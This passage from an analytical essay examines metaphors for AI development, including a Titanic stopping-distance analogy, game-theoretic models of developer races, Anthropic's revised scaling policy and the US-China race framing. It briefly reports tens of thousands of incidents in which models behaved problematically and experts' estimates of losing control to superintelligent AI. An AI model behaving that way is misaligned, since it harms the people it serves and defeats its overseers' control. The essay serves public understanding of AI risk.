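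*d* > *v·t* + *v²/2a*

In its chapter *The Collision*, the inquiry estimated *d* at about 500 yards. Tests on a sister ship showed that the *Titanic* would have covered 466 yards while turning as far as it did before the impact, and the inquiry allowed a few seconds for the order. At 22 knots, the ship would have covered the remaining 34 yards in just under three seconds.

The braking figure comes from the shipbuilder's naval architect, in *Testimony of Edward Wilding, recalled*. In a trial off Belfast Lough, a ship doing about 18 knots reversed its engines and stopped after 3 minutes 15 seconds and just over 3,000 feet, or roughly 1,000 yards. A ship slowing at a constant rate from 18 knots would cover 988 yards in that time, so the assumption of a constant rate is a reasonable one. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, which gives the following estimates:

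| | At 22 knots | At 11 knots |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction distance | 34 yards | 17 yards |
| Braking distance | 1,490 yards | 370 yards |
| Total needed | about 1,530 yards | about 390 yards |
| Sighting distance | about 500 yards | about 500 yards |

At 22 knots, the Titanic needed three times the available distance to stop. Halving the speed halves the reaction distance but cuts the braking distance to a quarter, so at 11 knots the ship could have stopped with about 110 yards to spare. It could have stopped in time from any speed up to around 12½ knots.

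These figures are rough. Wilding thought his trial overstated the distance a little. In a later reconstruction, summarised in Encyclopedia Titanica's *She Turned Two Points In 37 Seconds*, the ship turns only half as far and hits the iceberg 20 to 25 seconds after the order. The sighting distance would then be nearer 300 yards, and a ship doing 11 knots would still have hit the ice, though at roughly 5 knots.

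Lightoller had expected to see ice a mile and a half away, and more probably two. If he had been right, he would have had at least 2,600 yards of warning, and 22 knots would have been safe by a wide margin. But he overestimated *d*. Sailors often spotted icebergs by the waves breaking against them, and the sea was flat that night.

Each term has a counterpart in AI development:

- *v* is the speed at which AI systems gain capability. METR and Epoch AI both measure it, but in units that can't be converted into each other. It may also rise during the reaction time, whereas a ship doesn't speed up while the officer is making up his mind.
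- *d* is how far in advance anyone can see a dangerous capability coming. It has no agreed value. The AI safety researcher Connor Leahy, in IBTimes UK's *AI Whistleblower Warns Superintelligence Could Overtake Human Control by 2027*, says that developers often learn what a model can do only after its release, in which case *d* is zero or less.
- *t* is the time between a warning and a decision. It might be days for a company and years for a legislature, so it depends on whose reaction matters.
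- *a* is how quickly development could slow down once somebody had decided that it should. This is probably the least known of the four. Shipbuilders ran stopping trials, but nobody has ever tried to stop the whole AI industry. Stopping would also leave the models that people have already downloaded.

Nobody can therefore use the condition to calculate a safe speed for AI, but it is still useful for comparing remedies. Better tests would increase *d*, and a developer that can see further ahead can safely go faster, so improving the tests is partly a substitute for slowing down. Quicker decisions reduce *t*, but they achieve little if *a* is very small. The squared term should not carry over to AI, because it follows from the physics of steady braking, and there is no reason to think that halving the speed of AI progress would cut anything to a quarter.

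### The tip of the iceberg

People also call the known harms of AI "the tip of the iceberg". About nine-tenths of an iceberg is under water, and that part stands for the harms we don't know about.

AI companies already know about some of the hidden part of the iceberg. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating "tens of thousands of incidents" in which their models did things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The public has heard about only a few of these. Many of the others may be trivial, but outsiders can't tell, and the remedy is to make companies report them. Leahy, by contrast, is concerned about abilities that nobody, including the developer, has discovered yet. Companies can't report those, so the remedy is more testing and a better understanding of how the models work.

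The iceberg image also suggests a ratio of hidden to visible AI incidents that nobody has measured. The densities of ice and seawater determine how much of an iceberg is underwater, so a sailor who sees the top can estimate the rest. Nothing similar connects known AI incidents with unknown ones, so the hidden part might be enormous or quite small.

The iceberg stands for different things in two metaphors. In the *Titanic* comparison, AI development is the ship and the iceberg is a catastrophe in its path. In the "tip of the iceberg" metaphor, the iceberg is AI itself. A speaker who says that AI is heading for an iceberg and that we have seen only the tip switches from one meaning to the other. Making humanity the ship and AI the iceberg would be consistent, but slowing the ship would then mean slowing humanity while AI continued as before. It would also present AI as a natural hazard, although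 companies are building it deliberately.

### Rowing and steering

In *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny* (Cold Takes, 2021), Karnofsky compares the whole world to a ship and sorts people by what they want to do with it. Rowers want it to reach its present destination faster, by advancing science, technology and economic growth. Steerers want to find out what lies ahead and choose a better course. Anchorers want to hold the ship where it is or return it to where it was a generation or two ago. People who work for equity want fairer relations among those on board, and mutineers want to change who runs the ship and how.

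In Karnofsky's ship metaphor, a technology entrepreneur who wants faster AI and a researcher who wants to redirect it can both be trying to help the passengers while disagreeing about what is ahead. Karnofsky deliberately leaves open which of them is right, because that depends on where the ship is going. The *Titanic* comparison settles the question in advance, since readers already know that the ship hit an iceberg and sank.

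Karnofsky judges each group partly by its record. His best case for rowing is "We don't know why, but it seems to be going well", since life has improved for most people over the past two centuries. He thinks steering has a poor record. He considers historical Communism an embarrassing attempt at it, and knows of few cases, if any, in which people successfully anticipated and changed a development more than 10 or 20 years ahead. He still favours steering because, he argues, the ship used to be on the open sea, where nobody could see much ahead, but some obstacles are now visible, including climate change and advanced AI.

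This is consistent with his other essay, in which tests fail to show whether an AI system is dangerous, as the *Titanic* illustrates. The ship's officers knew hours in advance that they were approaching ice, but they saw the iceberg that sank it only at the last moment. General knowledge of this kind is enough to justify slowing down or taking another route, but not to decide which way to turn the wheel.

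A call to pause AI can be hard to place in the scheme because it resembles anchoring but could also be part of steering. Karnofsky mostly dislikes anchoring because he expects the world to keep changing quickly whatever anyone wants, though he accepts a milder form in which change is gradual enough for people to correct course as they go. Many steerers want to develop some technologies quickly and hold others back until they can be made safe, and a pause in one technology could be part of that.

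The usual *Titanic* comparison leaves out equity and mutiny, since the only aim is to avoid the iceberg. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by CBS News, thinks that if companies learn to control superintelligent AI, which would outperform people at essentially every mental task, a handful of people will hold more concentrated power than anyone in history. If he is right, the passengers could reach New York safely and still have reason to object to who was in charge.

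### Captains, ice reports and other voyages

Captain Smith could have slowed the ship with one order, and the inquiry found that no company instructions prevented him from changing course. No one person can slow AI development this way, but the difference is smaller than it looks, because Smith was following a practice of keeping course and speed near ice that competition had spread through all the shipping lines. Blaming one captain would not have ended that practice, and the inquiry recommended an international conference to consider, among other things, reducing speed near ice.

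The hazard is less certain than the Titanic's iceberg, because superintelligence remains hypothetical and people who fear it give very different estimates of the risk and its timing. In the CBS News report, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. The physicist Max Tegmark thinks that an unrestricted race would make losing control far more likely than not over the next few decades, and Kokotajlo's organisation expects superintelligence in one to ten years. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gives the US Congress "maybe a year" to act.

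Tegmark had earlier compared AI to an approaching asteroid in TIME's *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*. The first objection he addresses is "There is no asteroid". He cites a survey in which half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction. The survey collected opinions, whereas astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from observations.

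However, it would be unfair to demand certainty. At 11 p.m. on 14 April, the men on the bridge didn't know they would meet an iceberg either, and slowing down would have been right even if they had met no ice that night. But they had better grounds for expecting ice than we have for expecting an AI catastrophe, because other ships had already been through the area, seen the ice and sent back its position. No civilisation that we know of has developed advanced AI before us and reported what happened.

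People also chose the Titanic as a metaphor in hindsight, because it sank. Someone who had warned against speed near ice in 1911 could have watched liner after liner arrive safely, and would have seemed wrong each time. Similarly, a run of safe AI releases doesn't show that the warnings about AI are mistaken. But the sinking doesn't show that they are correct either, because people have also given warnings about thousands of ships that arrived safely and never became metaphors.

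## The race as a model of incentives between developers

People who call AI development a race usually worry that competition makes AI companies less careful. Each company might prefer to be more careful, but it expects to lose to the others if it is. Lord Mersey had a similar worry about ships' captains, whom he thought competition had probably taught to keep up their speed near ice. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of the race, which makes this metaphor easier to check than most, because anyone can change an assumption and see how the conclusion changes.

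### The parts of a race

A race needs rivals, a finish line, a prize that goes mainly to whoever arrives first, and a cost to slowing down.

AI developers have many rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries aiming to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do any kind of mental work people do. The people behind several of these projects dismissed concerns about safety. Far fewer organisations can afford to train the most capable models of the day, so the race among these *frontier developers* has only a handful of serious competitors.

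The finish line is harder to identify. If Good was right about an intelligence explosion, the first company to set one off might gain a lead that nobody could close, which would be a finish line of sorts. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), writing at OpenAI, call the case for this speculative in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They describe an alternative, the perpetual race, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead of each other but there is no finish line. They still want to hurry, especially when they are close together, but a company that falls behind can catch up later.

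It is also uncertain how much a company gains by being first. It may get patents, scarce computer chips, the best researchers, and customers who find switching inconvenient. But later companies can copy the leader's research, see what customers want, and wait until regulators have settled the rules. Askell and colleagues cite research in which latecomers often did better overall. Their own analysis assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which they present as a pessimistic scenario. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that openly available models are only months behind the best ones, which suggests that leads in AI are short. Even a lead of a few months could be decisive, though, if Good was right about an intelligence explosion.

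A company that slows down to test a model for three months releases it three months later. The staff and computers it uses for the tests could have been improving the next model instead.

People also use "race" more loosely, as in *arms race*, where states arm themselves against each other. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) distinguishes races to stockpile existing weapons from races to develop a new technology. Stockpiling weapons mainly risks war and wasted money. Developing a new technology can also cause accidents, such as the anthrax leak from a Soviet weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk that killed scores of people. "Arms race" suits states such as the US and China better than it suits companies, which sell AI to customers and don't aim it at each other.

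In a *race to the bottom*, competitors keep lowering a standard because each expects the others to lower theirs, while in a *race to the top* they keep raising it. Neither kind of race has a finish line or requires speed. The usual argument about AI safety is that companies are in a race to the bottom on safety because they are racing to build the most capable AI.

### Racing to the Precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this argument into a small model, which the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016. It works as follows:

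1. Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of skill, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. Precautions therefore slow a team down.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise, with probability 1 − *s*, it causes a disaster for everyone.
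5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works.

The letter *e* stands for *enmity*, or how much a team dislikes a rival's victory. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. The case of two teams that know each other's skill needs only a few lines of algebra. Call the leader's advantage in skill Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, so the most it can expect from winning is just under *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is worthwhile only if

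*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, or equivalently *s* > Δ/*e*

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/*e* without giving its rival a reason to overtake it. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. With half the enmity, it chooses 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If it chose 0.5, the rival could win with a safety level just under 0.3, for an expected payoff of just under 0.3, compared with 0.25 from losing.

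At half enmity, both teams would prefer full precautions, which would give the leader 1 instead of 0.4 and the other team 0.5 instead of 0.2. They can't reach that outcome without a binding agreement. At full enmity, the other team gets nothing in either case, so it has no reason to sign one.

A larger lead makes the race safer, and two equal teams take no precautions whatever. To get an overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues average over all the leads that chance might produce. They do this for teams that know everybody's skill, teams that know only their own, and teams that know nobody's, including their own. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

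| | Teams know nobody's skill | Teams know only their own | Teams know everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, full enmity | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, half enmity | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, full enmity | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, half enmity | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams generally mean more danger in this model, partly because the best two out of five are usually closer in skill than two teams on their own. But the risk can fall when skill matters much more than precautions and teams know only their own skill. With μ = 4 and half enmity, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because only unskilled teams cut corners and an unskilled team rarely beats four others.

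More surprisingly, ignorance is never worse than knowledge in the table and is usually safer, because a team that knows nothing prepares for an average race, while one that sees a close rival drops most of its precautions. But more information doesn't always add danger. At half enmity, teams that know everybody's skill are safer than teams that know only their own. This order reverses if skill matters more. With μ = 2 and two teams at full enmity, the risk is 0 percent when teams know nobody's skill, 33 percent when they know only their own, and 42 percent when they know everybody's.

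The model is useful for seeing whether a change raises or lowers the risk, but these percentages are not forecasts. Nobody can say whether OpenAI's lead over Google is 0.2 or 0.02 in the model's units, or whether a month of testing slows a company more than a talented researcher speeds it up. Even the direction of a change in risk depends on assumptions that later researchers have altered.

### Luck, rounds and real people

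In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins, although research involves a lot of luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of the model but make the score affect only the odds. If one side's score exceeds the other's by *d*, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−*md*))

where e is the usual mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. When *m* is 1, a score advantage of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning. When *m* is 10, it gives 88 percent, and as *m* grows further the formula approaches the certainty of the earlier model.

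More decisive races are usually more dangerous, since cutting corners is more likely to win them. Decisiveness also affects whether sharing information makes a race safer. When states learn each other's capabilities, those that find they are far apart compete less, while those that find they are close drop their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger except in very decisive races, so it is usually safer for states to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. They give the example of the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing to support it if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one.

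Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology is the next version of an existing one, and low decisiveness when researchers have to search widely for something that works. Frontier developers mostly seem to be improving on methods they all know, which suggests high decisiveness and would make publishing their relative positions more dangerous. But public rankings already show how their released models compare, so it may be too late to keep that secret, though developers can still hide unreleased models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that racing encourages such secrecy and makes public debate about the risks harder, which the formulas don't account for.

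Another change is to let the loser's precautions affect the danger too. This matters for AI because companies that come second also release their models. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this change makes the race riskier, since each side leaves some of the precautions to the other.

A large lead is not always safe. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models a race in which states can deploy a technology before they can control its risks. If the rivals are very hostile, the state that is behind may deploy a dangerous version to make up for its weakness, so the shared risk can fall when it catches up.

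*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the race as lasting many rounds, with teams copying whichever strategy earns more. Careful teams move at speed 1. Careless teams move faster, at speed *v*, but with probability *p* they lose everything they have earned. Suppose the final prize is so large and near that other income hardly matters. Two careful teams get half the prize each. Two careless teams also share it, but they finish *v* times as quickly, so each one's share is worth *v*(1 − *p*)/2. The teams are collectively better off being careful if *p* > 1 − 1/*v*.

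However, a careless team that meets a careful one takes the whole prize, worth *v*(1 − *p*), and leaves it with nothing. If teams meet both kinds of rival equally often, carefulness earns more only when ½ > *v*(1 − *p*)(1 + ½), which is the same as *p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*). For careless teams that are one and a half times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent:

| Chance that a careless team loses everything | What teams do | What would be best for them |
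|---|---|---|
| Above 78% | Take care | Take care |
| 33% to 78% | Cut corners | Take care |
| Below 33% | Cut corners | Cut corners |

Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps only in the middle row, because teams in the top row are careful anyway and rules in the bottom row would hold back useful innovation. With more teams, the middle row covers more cases and the top row covers none, since a larger group is more likely to contain at least one careless team that wins. When the prize is far away, careful teams do well for longer on their ordinary income, and Han and colleagues find some cases where a regulator should encourage risk.

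These conclusions should not be applied to catastrophic risk. In the main version of the model, a careless team's accident harms only that team. Han and colleagues also let the teams share the damage, but they still measure welfare as the average payoff of the teams in the race. A 30 percent chance of disaster is in the bottom row, where everyone is supposed to be better off without regulation. Forgoing regulation at that level of risk may be sensible if the disaster bankrupts a start-up, but not if it kills people outside the race.

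All of these models assume something about how competitors behave. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a game in which pairs of volunteers chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the game would last. Unsafe development immediately brought faster progress and more money, but it built up a risk to the player who chose it, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The players' appetite for risk didn't fully explain the unsafe choices. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind also contributed. Volunteers in a game may behave differently from chief executives, and here too the risk was private, but the finding makes it harder to blame corner-cutting only on reckless individuals.

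### When cooperation pays

Many people who regard an AI race as inevitable have a *prisoner's dilemma* in mind. In this game, each player does better by letting the other down, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. Here is an example with invented payoffs for one of two companies:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 3 | 0 |
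| Company is careless | 4 | 1 |

Carelessness pays 1 more in both columns, so two sensible companies end up with 1 each when they could have had 3.

Askell and colleagues argue that this result depends on the payoffs, which people can change. Suppose customers desert a company that is careless while its rival is careful, so that its payoff falls from 4 to 2. If the company thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*, it expects 3*p* from being careful and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from being careless, so being careful is better if *p* is more than a half. The game is now a *stag hunt*, named after hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Each company wants to cooperate as long as the other does, even though neither has become more altruistic.

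Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation between developers more likely: trust that others will cooperate, a larger gain when everyone is careful, a smaller loss for a company that is careful alone, a smaller gain for one that is careless alone, and a larger loss when everyone is careless. Drug companies want to be first too, but they haven't abandoned product safety. Askell and colleagues think this is mostly because regulators, courts and customers make carelessness expensive. They expect these pressures to be weaker for AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, many of the possible victims aren't customers, and a large enough disaster would cause more damage than any company could pay for.

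Repeated interaction also encourages cooperation. A company that expects to deal with the same rivals for years can reward them for being careful and retaliate if they aren't, which makes the game more like a stag hunt. But rivals need enough time to notice and respond, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge in a note that very rapid progress might make the game closer to one played only once. People who expect an intelligence explosion therefore have less reason to hope for cooperation than people who expect a perpetual race, even if they agree about everything else.

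*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the prisoner's dilemma more directly. It argues that racing raises the risks for the racer as well, that people may overestimate what the winner gets, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If these disadvantages are large enough, even a purely self-interested country or company could prefer not to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes a similar case for countries. In its model, a government either pauses or accepts a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and the advantage of winning can range from nothing to everything. Self-interest could then favour an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. Because the 15 percent and any figure for the advantage of winning are assumptions, the model can show only that a moratorium might be rational.

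### Race to the top

Anthropic has long claimed that a careful company can lead its competitors to be more careful too. In September 2023 it published its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic hoped that others would adopt similar policies, and that these would become industry standards or law.

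This happened to some extent. In a review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that some companies now use similar filters to block requests for help with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish such frameworks. GovAI describes the voluntary policies as a foundation for those laws.

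The order of events fits Anthropic's explanation, but it would also fit if the companies had all been responding to the same public pressure. Of the measures they copied, publishing a framework costs a company little, and Anthropic says that it introduced the biological-weapons protections at reasonable cost. *Racing to the Precipice* has no race to the top because precautions in the model only slow a team down. Outside the model, competitors can copy precautions that are cheap or that please customers and governments. A pause is expensive, so Anthropic's own promise to pause was the harder test.

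On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed that promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation hadn't yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. It also gave three other reasons: its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the US government had done little, and no company could achieve some of the strictest security measures alone.

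Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes its lead is significant. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at the frontier is taking strong precautions, it will match them and delay if necessary. These are two strategies from the models: using a lead to improve safety, as the leader does in *Racing to the Precipice*, and being careful when rivals are. Anthropic promises no delay when it has close competitors and one of them is careless, which is when the old pledge would have put it at the greatest disadvantage. In a clarification that April, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate.

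Futurism suggested that Anthropic might be following OpenAI, which also began with high principles and then took billions of dollars from Microsoft. In 2025, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* had already criticised an earlier weakening of the policy. Anthropic's change log for that spring shows that it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level one level in advance, and that it no longer required its security to stop theft by some kinds of insider.

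Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the new policy by saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if the company stopped training models. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, says in a personal defence, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the policy had always allowed for revision if other developers didn't make similar commitments, though people easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". The phrase comes from the story of Ulysses, who told his sailors to tie him up and ignore him if he begged to be released. On Karnofsky's account, the change is less of a betrayal, but the original pledge was also weaker than many people thought.

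The model helps clarify the disagreement between Kaplan and his critics. In the earlier example with two teams, a lead of 0.2 and half enmity, the equilibrium has a 60 percent chance of disaster. If the leader instead insists on complete safety whatever happens, its rival can win with a safety level just under 0.8, so the risk falls to about 20 percent. The leader loses the race, but its rival no longer has to sacrifice as much safety to win. If there is also a third team only 0.05 behind the second, however, those two race each other, the winner's safety level falls to 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and the risk rises to 90 percent. Kaplan's argument is therefore much stronger if several close rivals would keep racing after Anthropic stopped, as seems likely at present.

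But if every developer promises to be careful only when all its competitors are, they can all be careless without breaking their promises. Some developer has to be careful before the others are, and the original pledge was an attempt to do that.

### When the model applies

The race model assumes that the leading developer wins outright, or at least earns a large reward for being ahead. Without such a reward, a company has little to gain by dropping its precautions. An investor who thinks the second-best model will earn nearly as much as the best should therefore worry less about a delay than someone who expects the first superintelligent system to decide the future. A mistaken belief in such a reward can create the same pressure, because companies act on what they expect to win.

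Race models also assume a trade-off between speed and safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* asserts that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier. That is plausible for long tests before a release, but some safety work improves the product, and skipping precautions may slow a developer down if an incident forces it to stop and repair its systems, as happened in 2026. The trade-off probably holds for some precautions and not others, but the models represent all of them with a single number.

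Finally, the model applies only while the rivals have no enforceable agreement. Companies in some industries have agreed on minimum precautions while still competing on everything else. American nuclear operators, for example, set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. Askell and colleagues report that people generally consider it more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's scheme, possibly because a government regulator can monitor it and impose real penalties.

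Any such agreement depends on each developer being able to see what the others are doing. Askell and colleagues point out that it may be unclear whether a company is complying. AI developers would be hard to monitor because much of their riskiest work happens inside their own data centres before any release. Anthropic writes in its policy that the best solution is probably for third parties to judge the safety of all frontier developers, which would take that judgment away from the companies in the race.

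## The race between the United States and China as a reason for policy

A government can make competing companies follow the same safety rules, but no authority can do this for the United States and China, so American opponents of a rule can always object that China won't follow it. This objection is central to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race". The plan opens by claiming that the country "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI (quoted in Arbel and Tokson 2026, *The AI Race Isn’t Real*). The administration compared this race to the race to the Moon and promised to remove barriers to innovation.

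### How the phrase reached the White House

In 2017, China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to that plan. The same year, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

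Technology companies soon also used the race to argue against regulation. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, he warned that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

The phrase then spread into security policy. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Eric Schmidt chaired, warned that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans". It recommended increasing the Pentagon's AI spending fivefold and tightening export controls on chip-making equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. WIRED traced the policy to a handful of officials, including Jason Matheny, who had worked for the commission.

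In 2024, California's bill SB 1047 would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, though he gave other reasons. In 2025 lobbyists made the same argument for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1.

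Politicians of both parties cite the race with China as a reason for policy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz ("America has to beat China in the AI race") and the Democrat Maria Cantwell ("we want to win against China") from a single hearing. In his farewell address, President Biden asked for safeguards on AI and insisted that America should lead the world in it. In September 2026, President Trump pointed to America's lead over China when he dismissed calls for a slowdown.

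### What a delay costs

The slogan against SB 1047 relies on the unstated assumptions that Chinese developers have the same goal as American ones, that the tests would slow American companies enough to matter, and that the lead those companies would lose is worth more than the harm the tests would prevent.

How much a delay shortens a developer's lead depends on whether the follower is working independently or needs to see the leader's model first. OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. If OpenAI had tested o1 for three more months and released it in December, and DeepSeek was working independently, R1 would still have appeared in January and the lead would have shrunk to one month. But if DeepSeek needed to see o1 first, R1 would have slipped to April and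 the lead would still have been four months.

Arbel and Tokson think the second case is closer to the truth. OpenAI disclosed little about its methods, but the release showed everyone that the approach worked, so competitors knew where to put their effort. Followers can also train their models on a leading model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic says three Chinese companies did this with its models, using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. On this view, a leader that speeds up also speeds up its rival to some extent.

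The truth is probably somewhere between the two cases, since DeepSeek must have already had the staff and much of the knowledge. The distillation campaigns also count against the idea that China isn't competing. Some advantages do last. Arbel and Tokson accept that a few countries have led for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips, because these depend on factories and skills that nobody can copy from a published paper. Someone who accepts all this could reasonably worry less about delaying a model and more about who gets the chips.

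### Opposite policies on chips

The Biden administration restricted chip exports to China in order to win the race, and the Trump administration has loosened the restrictions for the same reason.

Some of Biden's officials thought that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it would gain a "decisive strategic advantage". *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* traces this term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who meant a lead large enough for "complete world domination". If the officials were right, every advanced chip sold to China would bring it closer to such a lead.

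Several of Trump's advisers don't expect AGI soon. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack", and he would rather have Chinese AI running on American chips than give China a reason to make its own chips. Nvidia, which sells the chips, agrees. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes national security experts' anger when the administration let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China. The administration has since allowed sales of the more powerful H200, with conditions.

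AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares the economic version of the race to securing oil and the military version to building nuclear weapons. The two have little in common:

| | Race to build AGI first | Race for customers |
|---|---|---|
| Finish line | The first AGI | None, though a large market share counts as winning |
| Prize | Lasting military superiority | Sales, and influence over technical standards |
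| Effect of selling China chips | China gets closer to AGI | Chinese companies keep depending on American suppliers |
| Implied remedy | Restrict exports | Promote exports |

Calling AI a race doesn't help anyone decide whether to sell advanced chips to China. It would help to know whether AGI is near and how well China can manage without American suppliers. The evidence on the second question is mixed. In a debate reported by IT Brief UK, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund defended the controls by quoting the complaint of DeepSeek's chief executive that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". A commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) rates Huawei's Ascend 910C chip as comparable to the best American ones. Both could be right if Huawei can make good chips but not enough of them.

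### Whether China is racing

People disagree about whether China is trying to reach AGI first and use it to dominate, but hardly anyone denies that it competes with the United States in AI.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, rejects the stronger claim in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes his conclusion that the story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) objects that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. On that account, the race to AGI is mostly among American companies.

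Transformer gives more detailed evidence. China's main blueprint for AI, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on getting AI into industry, chiefly to help the economy and cope with an ageing population, and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and China's top economic planners compare AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI has raised around $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

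Published plans are limited evidence, because a government that was secretly racing would hardly announce it. It is more telling that China has made no move to pool its computing power in one national effort, which would probably be needed to match the American companies and would be hard to hide. Transformer's article isn't independent support for Ó hÉigeartaigh, since it draws on a paper he co-wrote. It also dwells on the financial motives of people who promote the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, wrote a well-known essay urging America to beat China to AGI and now runs a hedge fund that invests in chips and energy. Such motives don't show that the promoters' claims are false.

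The opposing case starts with China's statements and actions. Its leaders set a date for the country to become a world leader in AI, and Foreign Policy (2018) reported a goal of building a $150 billion AI sector by 2030. The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba all say they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also cites the Bank of China's announcement of a trillion-yuan investment and a Reuters report that China has told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States.

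If Chinese companies' best models are only months behind American ones, China doesn't need a crash programme today, because it could decide to race later and begin near the front. Its present intentions are therefore less reassuring than they would be if it were ten years behind.

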